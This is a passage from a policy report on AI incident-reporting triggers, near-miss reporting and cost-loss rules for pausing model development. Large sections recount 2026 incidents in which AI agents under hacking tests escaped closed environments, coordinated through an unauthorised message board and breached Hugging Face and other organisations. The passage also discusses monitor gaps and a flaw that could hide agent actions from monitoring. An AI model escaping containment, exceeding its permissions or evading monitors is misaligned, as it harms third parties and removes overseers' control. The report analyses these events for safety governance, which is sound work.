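| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert police to violent chats before a Canadian school shooting | Discard | AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with generative AI | Escalate | Pattern with severity level 4 to 5 |
| A linked network seeds the internet with disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity level 4 to 5 |

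Five incidents led to escalation, two led to alerts and three were discarded. In four of the five escalations, the assessors grouped related events. A rule applied to each event separately could have missed much of the harm. Grok's images, for example, came from thousands of users who were not coordinating.

The espionage case was the only escalation that did not depend on a pattern. It also shows that even a serious incident can be hard to verify. Anthropic developed the model, detected the campaign, investigated it and published the findings. Outside researchers could not confirm Anthropic's core claims.

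The test is limited evidence for the criteria. It covered only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. None of the ten met a condition for immediate escalation as it actually occurred, so only hypothetical variants tested the part of the scheme meant for the most serious dangers. The three discarded incidents were all excluded because of causation or scope, none because the harm was minor, so the results give little indication of how often the criteria would raise a false alarm over a trivial event.

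### A ricin plot with no confirmed AI

Of the ten cases, the alleged ricin plot most closely resembles the weapons threat in company frameworks. After arrests in Gujarat in November 2025, Indian authorities seized precursor chemicals and found evidence of reconnaissance at possible targets. But no public evidence established that anyone had used an AI tool, and the accused was a qualified doctor with some knowledge of toxicology. The case therefore did not meet the first criterion.

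Discarding it was reasonable on that evidence. A trigger that fired at every suspected poison plot would raise false alarms about AI whenever the plotters had relied on books or their own training. But the missing evidence may exist. Indian investigators and OpenAI would hold any relevant ChatGPT records, and Gomez and colleagues think law enforcement is unlikely to share its data.

If investigators confirmed that AI had helped produce the ricin, the same plot would meet the third criterion and require immediate escalation, the most urgent response, even though nobody had died. Without that confirmation, it leads to no action. Gomez and colleagues ask whether such cases need a "hold for investigation" status. A company could adopt a similar rule that requires it to search its own records, but not to pause, when a case is credible but unconfirmed.

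People might still disagree about what those records show. If a doctor had asked a chatbot about ricin, investigators would need to know whether the answers added anything to what he had learned elsewhere. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk makes a related distinction by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

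### Four designs that miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules that can cause incidents to be missed. The most direct is a requirement for confirmed harm, which delays action on stolen model weights or credible help with weapons until the damage may be irreversible. Their own scheme therefore includes conditions for immediate escalation.

Triggers based on incidents can also miss a pattern when each incident is assessed on its own. Grouping incidents helps, but someone has to decide which events belong together and how long to keep looking for more. The proposed scheme uses a limited time window, and the Russian influence campaign exposed a weakness in it. If the next linked incident is discovered after the window has closed, the scheme has no way to add it to the group.

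Triggers can also miss incidents when their legal wording is hard to apply. During a fast-moving incident, a company may struggle to decide whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on measurable substitutes for such wording and testing them on realistic cases.

Even measurable scales can miss important harms. The severity scale in the stress test worked better for deaths and financial losses than for distress or loss of dignity. It also had no adjustment for harm to children, although children were among the victims of the Grok images. That case escalated because the images crossed borders, not because of its severity score.

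Triggers based on separate incidents also do not suit continuous harms. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure does not establish that ChatGPT caused them. But if the share rose to 0.10 percent with the same number of users, about 214,000 more people a week would show these risk factors, without any single event to report.

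A trigger for this kind of harm would need an agreed baseline and a limit on how far the rate could rise above it, much as financial regulators monitor fraud losses. Without an agreed baseline, the trigger would fire either constantly or never. Currently, each developer in effect chooses its own.

### What a clean record can show

If a type of catastrophe has never happened, people may reasonably ask why a company should pay to prevent it. The answer depends on how long the record is. The earlier calculation for test requests also applies to time. After n years without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n per year.

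Suppose ten companies have each offered advanced models for three years without a catastrophe. If we treat each company's year as a separate trial, there are 30 trials:

upper bound ≈ 3/30 = 0.1 per company per year

The clean record is therefore consistent with each company causing one catastrophe a decade, or one a year across the ten companies. The industry would need 300 years without a catastrophe to bring its upper bound down to 1 percent a year.

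The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But we can hardly tell from the record whether the rate is zero or high enough to matter. If the industry caused a catastrophe once a century on average, there would still be about a 97 percent chance of seeing none in three years.

The calculation also assumes that every company-year carries the same risk and that investigators would recognise every event. If models became capable of causing the catastrophe only six months ago, the relevant record shrinks from 30 company-years to five, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 0.6. If investigators would recognise only a quarter of AI-related events as AI-related, the original bound rises fourfold, to 0.4.

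Some fields record a much larger share of their incidents than others. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation reporting systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. The main AI incident databases rely on voluntary public submissions and often lack the information needed to learn from an event, so a period with few reports is weaker evidence that few incidents occurred.

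A lack of incidents is more informative about common harms than rare ones. If a fault occurred in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations would contain about 100 cases. A company that checked all million conversations and found no cases could be confident that the fault was much rarer than one in 10,000.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

Near misses can make a short record more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 near misses for every catastrophe. Six near misses in 30 company-years would then suggest a rate of 0.2 near misses, and about 0.01 catastrophes, per company per year. For ten companies, that would be one catastrophe a decade, so the industry would have a warning before the first one. But this estimate depends on the ratio of 20 to one, which nobody can know in advance for a new kind of disaster.

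Wei and Heim include near misses in their definition of an incident, but Gomez and colleagues find that no binding AI framework requires companies to report them as events in their own right. The EU code of practice mentions them only as part of other duties. In the stress test, the near-miss criterion caught the exposed Moltbook database. Security researchers had reached about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes, and the company secured the database within hours of hearing from them. Little harm resulted, but an attacker with the same access could have done far more.

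The case for mandatory reporting is that outsiders cannot count on a developer to voluntarily report an early danger that only it can see, when doing so might bring bad publicity or delay a product. In the ten cases they studied, Gomez and colleagues found that developers held much of the missing data and were unlikely to share it with an incident registry unless the law required it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, prefers voluntary channels for near misses and other early signs. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that "overly broad mandatory reporting triggers" could discourage companies from sharing warnings. Too many minor reports could also hide the serious ones, and vague definitions would lead companies to report different things.

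Wei and Heim explain that a reporting system can aim at learning or at accountability, and that few systems manage both. People are less likely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and Wei and Heim suggest that AI may also need separate systems for learning and accountability.

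But voluntary sharing among companies gives the public little to act on. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures, and it is still exploring how to share information with governments. The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 review of company practices found it unclear how, in detail, the agreement was being implemented. If a company tells only its competitors about a near miss, nobody outside the industry can tell whether the incident should have triggered a commitment.

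The two sides disagree less about the most serious events. The Forum wants mandatory reporting to use precise definitions and concrete thresholds. A short list of events, such as theft of model weights, expert-level help with weapons and loss of control, could meet that standard without requiring confirmed harm. Companies could report less serious near misses voluntarily, with protection from penalties. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which gives companies one less reason to withhold them.

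In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for "potential serious incidents" while models are being trained or evaluated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It meant conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A duty to monitor would help developers detect such incidents, but the state would learn of them only if the law also required developers to report them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) likewise argues that California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

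## What did the confirmed incidents of 2026 change?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. In response, both companies paused some of their work, for periods of 11 days to several weeks. Only one of the main pauses, at OpenAI, clearly followed from a rule published in advance, and test results triggered it, not an incident.

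### The July breach

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do, and relied on a closed environment to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. From 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks reached the internet and looked for answers there. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. According to METR's figures in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

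Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected the two events the next day and announced its part on 21 July.

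OpenAI then acted quickly. It stopped the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, according to its technical report on the incident. It also paused runs of its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and decided case by case which runs could resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced longer pauses. It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement and restarted on 28 August.

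### Anthropic's disclosure and OpenAI's second escape

Anthropic's incidents also began in tests of hacking ability. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The public learned of the earliest tests more than three months after they took place. Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

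In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere as similar to the Hugging Face breach but less severe. He argues that every leading developer should act as if that breach had been its own.

OpenAI's September incident was much smaller. An agent in training had to find information about a person using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised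 what it did.

A restriction on internet access during training outlasted the pause. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those safeguards would be.

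After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about other unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The severity of most of these incidents is not public, but their number suggests a count of confirmed incidents depends heavily on how hard a developer looks for them.

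### What the responses cost

OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the cost. The table lists the main responses and whether a published commitment required each one.

| Response | When | Duration or cost | Published trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops the research model behind the breach | 20 to 25 July | Model locked in restricted storage | None identified |
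| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | None identified |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Delay to future models | None identified |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks stricter controls | From 7 August | Many workloads still paused on 18 August | "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework |
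| OpenAI extends monitoring to more training and tests | August | About 20 percent of the computing used to run the monitored models | "Critical" level for the extra Astra monitoring only |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses some training | Disclosed 31 August | Several weeks for the training | None identified |
| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | September | 11 days | None identified in a published framework; an internal safety case had failed |

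OpenAI's two pauses took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, about a third. The August pause applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and the September pause also covered tests and any use of tools.

OpenAI estimates the overhead of monitoring at a fifth of the computing used to run the monitored models, which is only part of the company's total computing. If those models used half of the total, the overhead would be 10 percent of it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the overhead by calling it "a fifth of the machine". Unlike a pause, though, monitoring is a continuing use of resources.

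Cutting models off from the internet is also inconvenient. InfoCom reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. He thought separating AI data centres from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI avoided some of this burden by building an offline collection of web pages for its models to use.

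### Did a written trigger require any of this?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force in July. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the framework's main commitments depend on what a model can do. At "High", the framework requires safeguards before release, but this did not apply to the July test because OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind the breach. The requirement at "Critical" also covers development, so it would have applied regardless of release plans, but OpenAI had not designated any model "Critical".

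The behaviour in the breach resembled two other items in the framework, "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards". OpenAI had placed both among its "Research Categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. They could not trigger the framework's main commitments until OpenAI moved them into the categories it tracks. In its survey of company policies, METR describes commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. A model that breaks into another company does not automatically trigger such a commitment either.

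thezvi disagrees about OpenAI's case, arguing in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that the framework required OpenAI to treat the research model as "Critical" after the breach. The definition supports him to some extent where it describes attacking a well-defended target given only a general goal. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI concludes in its technical report that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

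However, the definition concerns what one model can do, while in July hundreds of agents, running on more than one model, pooled their work. They also used passwords and other credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The framework's writers may not have considered whether a group of agents counts as a model. If it does, an incident can be proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a framework with no incident trigger could still require a response to the incident.

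OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European rules, was also in force. OpenAI said it applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to those obligations, but referred only to the Preparedness Framework when it announced its August pauses.

The Astra restrictions are the clear case of a written trigger. Once OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" ability, its framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

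Anthropic's halts seem to have been improvised. Under the policy in force on 30 July, Anthropic had no separate threshold for cyberattacks and promised delays only for models past the automated-research threshold. It did not declare that threshold met until November.

The September pause was somewhere between a written trigger and improvisation. OpenAI had approved the training run based on a safety case which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, so the safety case no longer justified the run. To end the pause, OpenAI said it had to confirm that the gap was closed and complete further attacks on its own defences. These conditions made the pause closer to an if-then commitment than the August pause, for which OpenAI had named the work it wanted to finish but no specific test to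 pass. But outsiders had not seen the safety case beforehand, and the September pause stopped only one run, not all similar work.

### The decision to rewrite the framework

On 18 August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The new version would bring together the safeguards for training and deployment, and better reflect the environments in which models operate. Constantin describes this as a rewrite, where OpenAI used the milder word "evolve", and says the Astra results and the breach prompted it.

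The breach exposed a gap in the framework, which concentrates on release and so gives most protection to the version of a model that customers use. In July, the least protected version was a research model inside OpenAI, which ran without the instructions and software that surround the company's models in ChatGPT. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with those protections in place, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

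OpenAI also began to write triggers based on model behaviour. By 26 August it was developing a severity scale for events such as attempts to get round restrictions, unauthorised coordination between agents and attacks on another company's controls. Each level would have a set response. For training runs, the responses would be to contain the problem immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one. The protocol would also specify who may stop work and who may approve its restart, which had been unclear in July.

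Accounts differed on who would apply the new rules. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team. The company denied this and said research leaders for each area of risk reported to its head of safety.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach, and some came early enough to prevent it.

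| Date | Warning | Time before 11 July | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | About 46 days | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to the hacking test | 14 days | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
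| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | 6 days | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and revoked credentials; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |

These warnings were near misses or small incidents, not capability scores. They were more specific than the hacking results AISI had published in April, because OpenAI's own agents, in its own systems, were doing much of what they would later do to Hugging Face. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

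The June alert is the most telling of the three. A tool detected the activity, and the people who investigated it correctly linked it to the test and the message board. But OpenAI had no if-then commitment under which that finding would stop the test.

OpenAI had previously stopped a model because of smaller incidents. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's disclosure of 20 July, the day before the company announced its part in the breach. An internal model built for long tasks had repeatedly tried to escape its restrictions and often succeeded. OpenAI took it offline for months and developed new safeguards, including training it to keep following its instructions over time. The post leaves open whether this was the model in the breach.

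That earlier pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop a model without a breach at another company. But the protections did not cover every setting in which similar models ran. The company's monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning and actions, covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the hacking tests. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this gap arose because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

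OpenAI found other signs in the records only afterwards. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and passed messages without permission. Another warning sign was that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Developers can measure the share of unsolved tasks with almost no effort, and a high share might show where agents are most likely to look for a way round the rules.

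### Replaying July with new monitors

On 29 October, OpenAI published the results of replaying July's recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment, according to Business Today. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after leaving that environment.

There was enough time in July for even a slow response. When the model reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The same delay in July would still have left more than 27 hours before the breach.

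The replay is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. During its investigation, OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting the types of behaviour seen in July. If the replayed system benefited from that work, it was tested on behaviour that had helped to shape it. Recorded agents also cannot change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor, whereas live agents might.

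The September incident is a fairer test because it was new, but it is a single success. A monitor that detects only 5 percent of escapes would still catch a single escape one time in 20, so after one catch in one attempt, the true detection rate could be as low as 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Escapes that the monitors missed would also be less likely to become known. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this, The Straits Times reports.

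The September incident also tested whether staff would act on an alert. Since August, OpenAI had expected staff to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert had that priority, they missed the deadline by about two hours. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and OpenAI later admitted to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

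OpenAI responded in November by announcing a central stop system called Control Room, which cuts off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, no job can get output if the system itself fails, and any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. This solves the mechanical problem of September, but a person or a monitor still has to decide to send the instruction, which is the step that went wrong on 27 June. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

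### Was it the incidents or the test results?

The breach may have moved OpenAI to act when months of rising test scores had not, and some of the people involved described it that way. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters in August that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* also attributes the two-week pause to the breach.

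OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident "and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model", which had taken no part in the breach. Chief executive Sam Altman did not mention Hugging Face in the part of his 18 August post that ETV Bharat quotes. He wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A company may prefer to attribute a slowdown to a powerful new model because that sounds better than attributing it to an accident.

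The dates help separate the causes. The July stops came before OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, and they targeted the model and systems involved in the breach, so the incident explains them. The incident and the test results each explain part of the extra monitoring. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was only at "High", and OpenAI had been treating models as "High" in cybersecurity since February without this requirement, so its threshold cannot explain the change. On 7 August, OpenAI went further for Astra because of the test results and required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

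The cause of the two-week pause is harder to determine. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If two full weeks had passed by then, it began no later than 4 August, before the company concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might be "Critical". That would suggest the breach was the first cause. But "two weeks" may be approximate, and Altman's wording on 18 August does not make clear whether the pause had ended. The hold on the largest run lasted until 28 August, when both concerns were active.

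Test results had also led OpenAI to add safeguards in February, but not to pause training. OpenAI had not yet seen signs of a "Critical" model, so stronger results might have led it to pause. No company saw such signs in 2026 without a recent incident, so we cannot tell whether test results alone would have been enough to prompt a pause.

Amodei's essay suggests why the two kinds of evidence had more effect together. His first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the breach. He accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He took the breach as evidence of what agents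 might do without instructions, and the pace of progress gave him a reason to expect the next case to be worse. The forecast is his own judgement, and he runs a company that competes with OpenAI.

OpenAI's behaviour in September is the best evidence that the breach changed how it responds to warnings. On 27 June, its staff had let a test continue after learning that agents were using an unauthorised message board and moving through the internal network. On 20 September, one agent reached one chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Its models were more capable by September, which may partly explain why it did much more, but the behaviour it had seen in June was more alarming.

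## How should false alarms be weighed against late ones?

OpenAI risked stopping too late when it let its hacking test continue in June, and risked stopping unnecessarily when it paused training for 11 days in September. These two mistakes rarely do equal harm. Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule to weigh such mistakes, which requires only the cost of a precaution, the loss it would prevent, and the probability of the danger.

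### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss L if it is. If p is the probability of danger, doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. The precaution is worthwhile when this exceeds C:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. When the shepherd boy raises the alarm, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, so C is $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. C/L is 10 percent, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is higher than that. He would still be serving the village well if up to 90 percent of his alarms were false, as long as the villagers kept coming.

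For AI, a delay that costs society $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe is worthwhile if the catastrophe is more than 1 percent likely. By the same rule, a company's standard of proof implies how much safeguards cost relative to the harm they would prevent. If it adds safeguards only when it is 90 percent sure of danger, it is acting as if they cost 90 percent as much as the harm. If it instead adds them unless it is 95 percent sure of safety, it is acting as if they cost 5 percent as much.

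Few precautions prevent the whole loss. If a precaution prevents only a fraction e of it, the rule becomes:

p > C / (e × L)

If a safeguard costs 10 percent of the loss it is meant to prevent (C/L = 10 percent) and works perfectly, it is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 10 percent. If it stops only 60 percent of the harm, the chance must be above 16.7 percent. Less effective safeguards therefore need stronger evidence of danger than better ones at the same cost, although people often propose them because the evidence is weak.

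### What an alarm is worth

A developer never observes p directly. It has a prior estimate and a test that makes mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of new models have some dangerous ability, and the test raises an alarm for 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test catches 18 of them. It also raises an alarm for 98 of the 980 harmless models. This gives:

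chance of danger after an alarm = 18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 15.5 percent

chance of danger after a clean result = 2 / (2 + 882) ≈ 0.2 percent

About 84 percent of the alarms are false, even though the test flags only 10 percent of harmless models. People use the term "false alarm rate" for both figures, which can make a test sound better or worse than it is.

Whether to act on an alarm still depends on C/L. The table compares the average cost per model under three policies, assuming that L is 100 units and that the precaution prevents the whole loss.

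| C/L | Never act | Always act | Act only on an alarm | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.21 | Always act |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.32 | Act on an alarm |
| 10% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.36 | Act on an alarm |
| One third | 2.0 | 33.3 | 4.07 | Never act |

When C/L is 1 percent, acting on the alarm is right even though most alarms are false, because the 15.5 percent chance that an alarm is true is far above 1 percent. When C/L is one third, acting is wrong, and a developer that followed the test would do twice as badly as one that ignored it. The test result should change the decision only when C/L is between about 0.2 and 15.5 percent. Below that range, the developer should take the precaution even after a clean result. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that a warning is worth most when C/L equals the underlying frequency of the event, here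 2 percent. At that ratio, a developer without the test would have no reason to prefer acting to not acting.

### Moving the threshold

The developer can also change the score at which the test raises an alarm. Raising this alert threshold flags fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) represents this trade-off with a simple curve on which the odds of an alarm for a real event are a fixed multiple of the odds for a non-event. A curve of this kind that passes through the example's test (90 percent and 10 percent) gives the following results for 1,000 models, with L again at 100 units.

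| Alert threshold | Dangerous models caught (of 20) | Harmless models flagged (of 980) | Chance of danger after an alarm | Average cost, C/L at 1% | Average cost, C/L at one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 10 | 48% | 1.12 | 1.73 |
| Middle | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 0.32 | 4.07 |
| Low | 19 | 196 | 9% | 0.31 | 7.26 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches about one more dangerous model and stops 98 more harmless ones. That is barely worth doing if stopping a harmless model does a hundredth as much harm as the catastrophe, and far from worth doing if it does a third as much. In the second case, only the high threshold results in a smaller loss than never acting (2.0), even though it misses more than half of the dangerous models. A developer that plans to respond to an alarm with a long pause therefore has good reason to set a higher threshold than one that plans to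 add a classifier.

These averages count one loss of 100 units the same as 100 losses of one unit. Many people would accept a higher average loss to avoid the single large one, which favours more false alarms. In Stephenson's example, a hazard has a 1 in 30 chance of occurring each day for a month, and C/L is 10 percent. The threshold with the lowest average loss gives false alarms on about 8 percent of safe days and catches just under half of the hazards. The threshold that minimises losses in the rare, very bad months gives false alarms on 23 percent of safe days and catches about three quarters of the hazards.

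Rarity, by contrast, weakens the case for acting on an alarm. If only one model in 10,000 were dangerous, an alarm from the same test would raise the probability to 0.09 percent, and acting on it would be wrong even if C/L were 1 percent. At that ratio, the test would have to flag fewer than about 0.9 percent of harmless models for its alarms to be worth acting on. A larger L can make up for a lower probability, but Stephenson points out that losses have an upper limit, so C/L cannot keep shrinking as events become rarer.

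### Should a developer wait for a better test?

Lead time affects the rule through e, the fraction of the loss that the response still prevents. Suppose an alarm has put the chance of danger at 15.5 percent, L is 100, a full year of precautions costs 10, and starting them at once would prevent all the harm. A conclusive test will be ready in three months. If the developer waits for the test and acts only if the danger is real, it will pay for precautions less often, but they may come too late to prevent all the harm. Waiting has the lower expected cost only if late action would still prevent at least 46 percent of the harm.

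There is a better option if the precautions can start immediately and end early. The developer can adopt them for three months at a cost of 2.5, then lift them if the model passes the conclusive test. On average this costs:

2.5 + 0.155 × 7.5 ≈ 3.7

OpenAI followed a similar course with Astra in August 2026, restricting work on the model while it gathered stronger evidence.

A temporary precaution is attractive because a company can use a pause to learn and then end it, but cannot recall a pathogen or a published set of weights. But delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies while a company holds back a model that would have helped find a treatment. A fair estimate of C has to include such losses, which grow with the length of the pause.

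### Cheaper responses and second tests

Graded responses let a developer act on weaker evidence. Suppose extra monitoring costs 0.5 units and prevents half of a 100-unit loss, while a pause costs 10 units and prevents 90 percent of it. Monitoring is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 1 percent (0.5/50). If the pause were the only option, it would be worthwhile above about 11 percent (10/90). But replacing monitoring with the pause costs 9.5 more units and prevents only 40 more units of harm, so when both are available, the pause is worthwhile only above about 24 percent (9.5/40). After the 15.5 percent alarm, the developer should therefore monitor and not pause, even though pausing would be better than doing nothing.

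A more accurate but costlier second test can help decide whether to take the most expensive step. Suppose the developer runs it only on the 11.6 percent of models that set off the first alarm, and that it detects 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. A second alarm raises the chance of danger from 15.5 to 89 percent, which justifies acting even with C/L at one third. A clean second result lowers it to 1.8 percent, close to the chance before either test. At that C/L ratio, the average cost per model is 0.99 units plus the cost of the second tests. The total is lower than for the high threshold in the earlier table as long as each second test costs less than about 6.4 units, or 6.4 percent of the loss from a catastrophe.

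Repeated testing can reduce both kinds of error or make one of them worse, depending on how the developer uses the results. A developer that acts on any single alarm and tests ten harmless models has a 65 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it instead tests each model three times and acts only when at least two of the three tests raise an alarm, the detection rate rises from 90 to 97 percent and the false alarm rate falls from 10 to 3 percent. A model that met this threshold would have a 41 percent chance of being dangerous.

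This assumes that the tests err independently. A model that recognises the first test will probably recognise the second and third, and questions that leaked into the training data will mislead testers every time they are used. Three different tests therefore give better evidence than one test run three times. In biology, the natural second test is a laboratory trial, but such trials have so far taken too long to settle decisions about the models they evaluate.

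### How late will the alarm be?

The cost-loss rule treats testing as a single event, but a developer tests a series of increasingly capable models. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this process by placing danger on a single scale and giving the tests a sensitivity at each point. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. A test cannot detect more danger than a model poses, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

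If the sensitivity is a constant k, and models have moved a distance x past a danger threshold, the chance that testers have noticed is:

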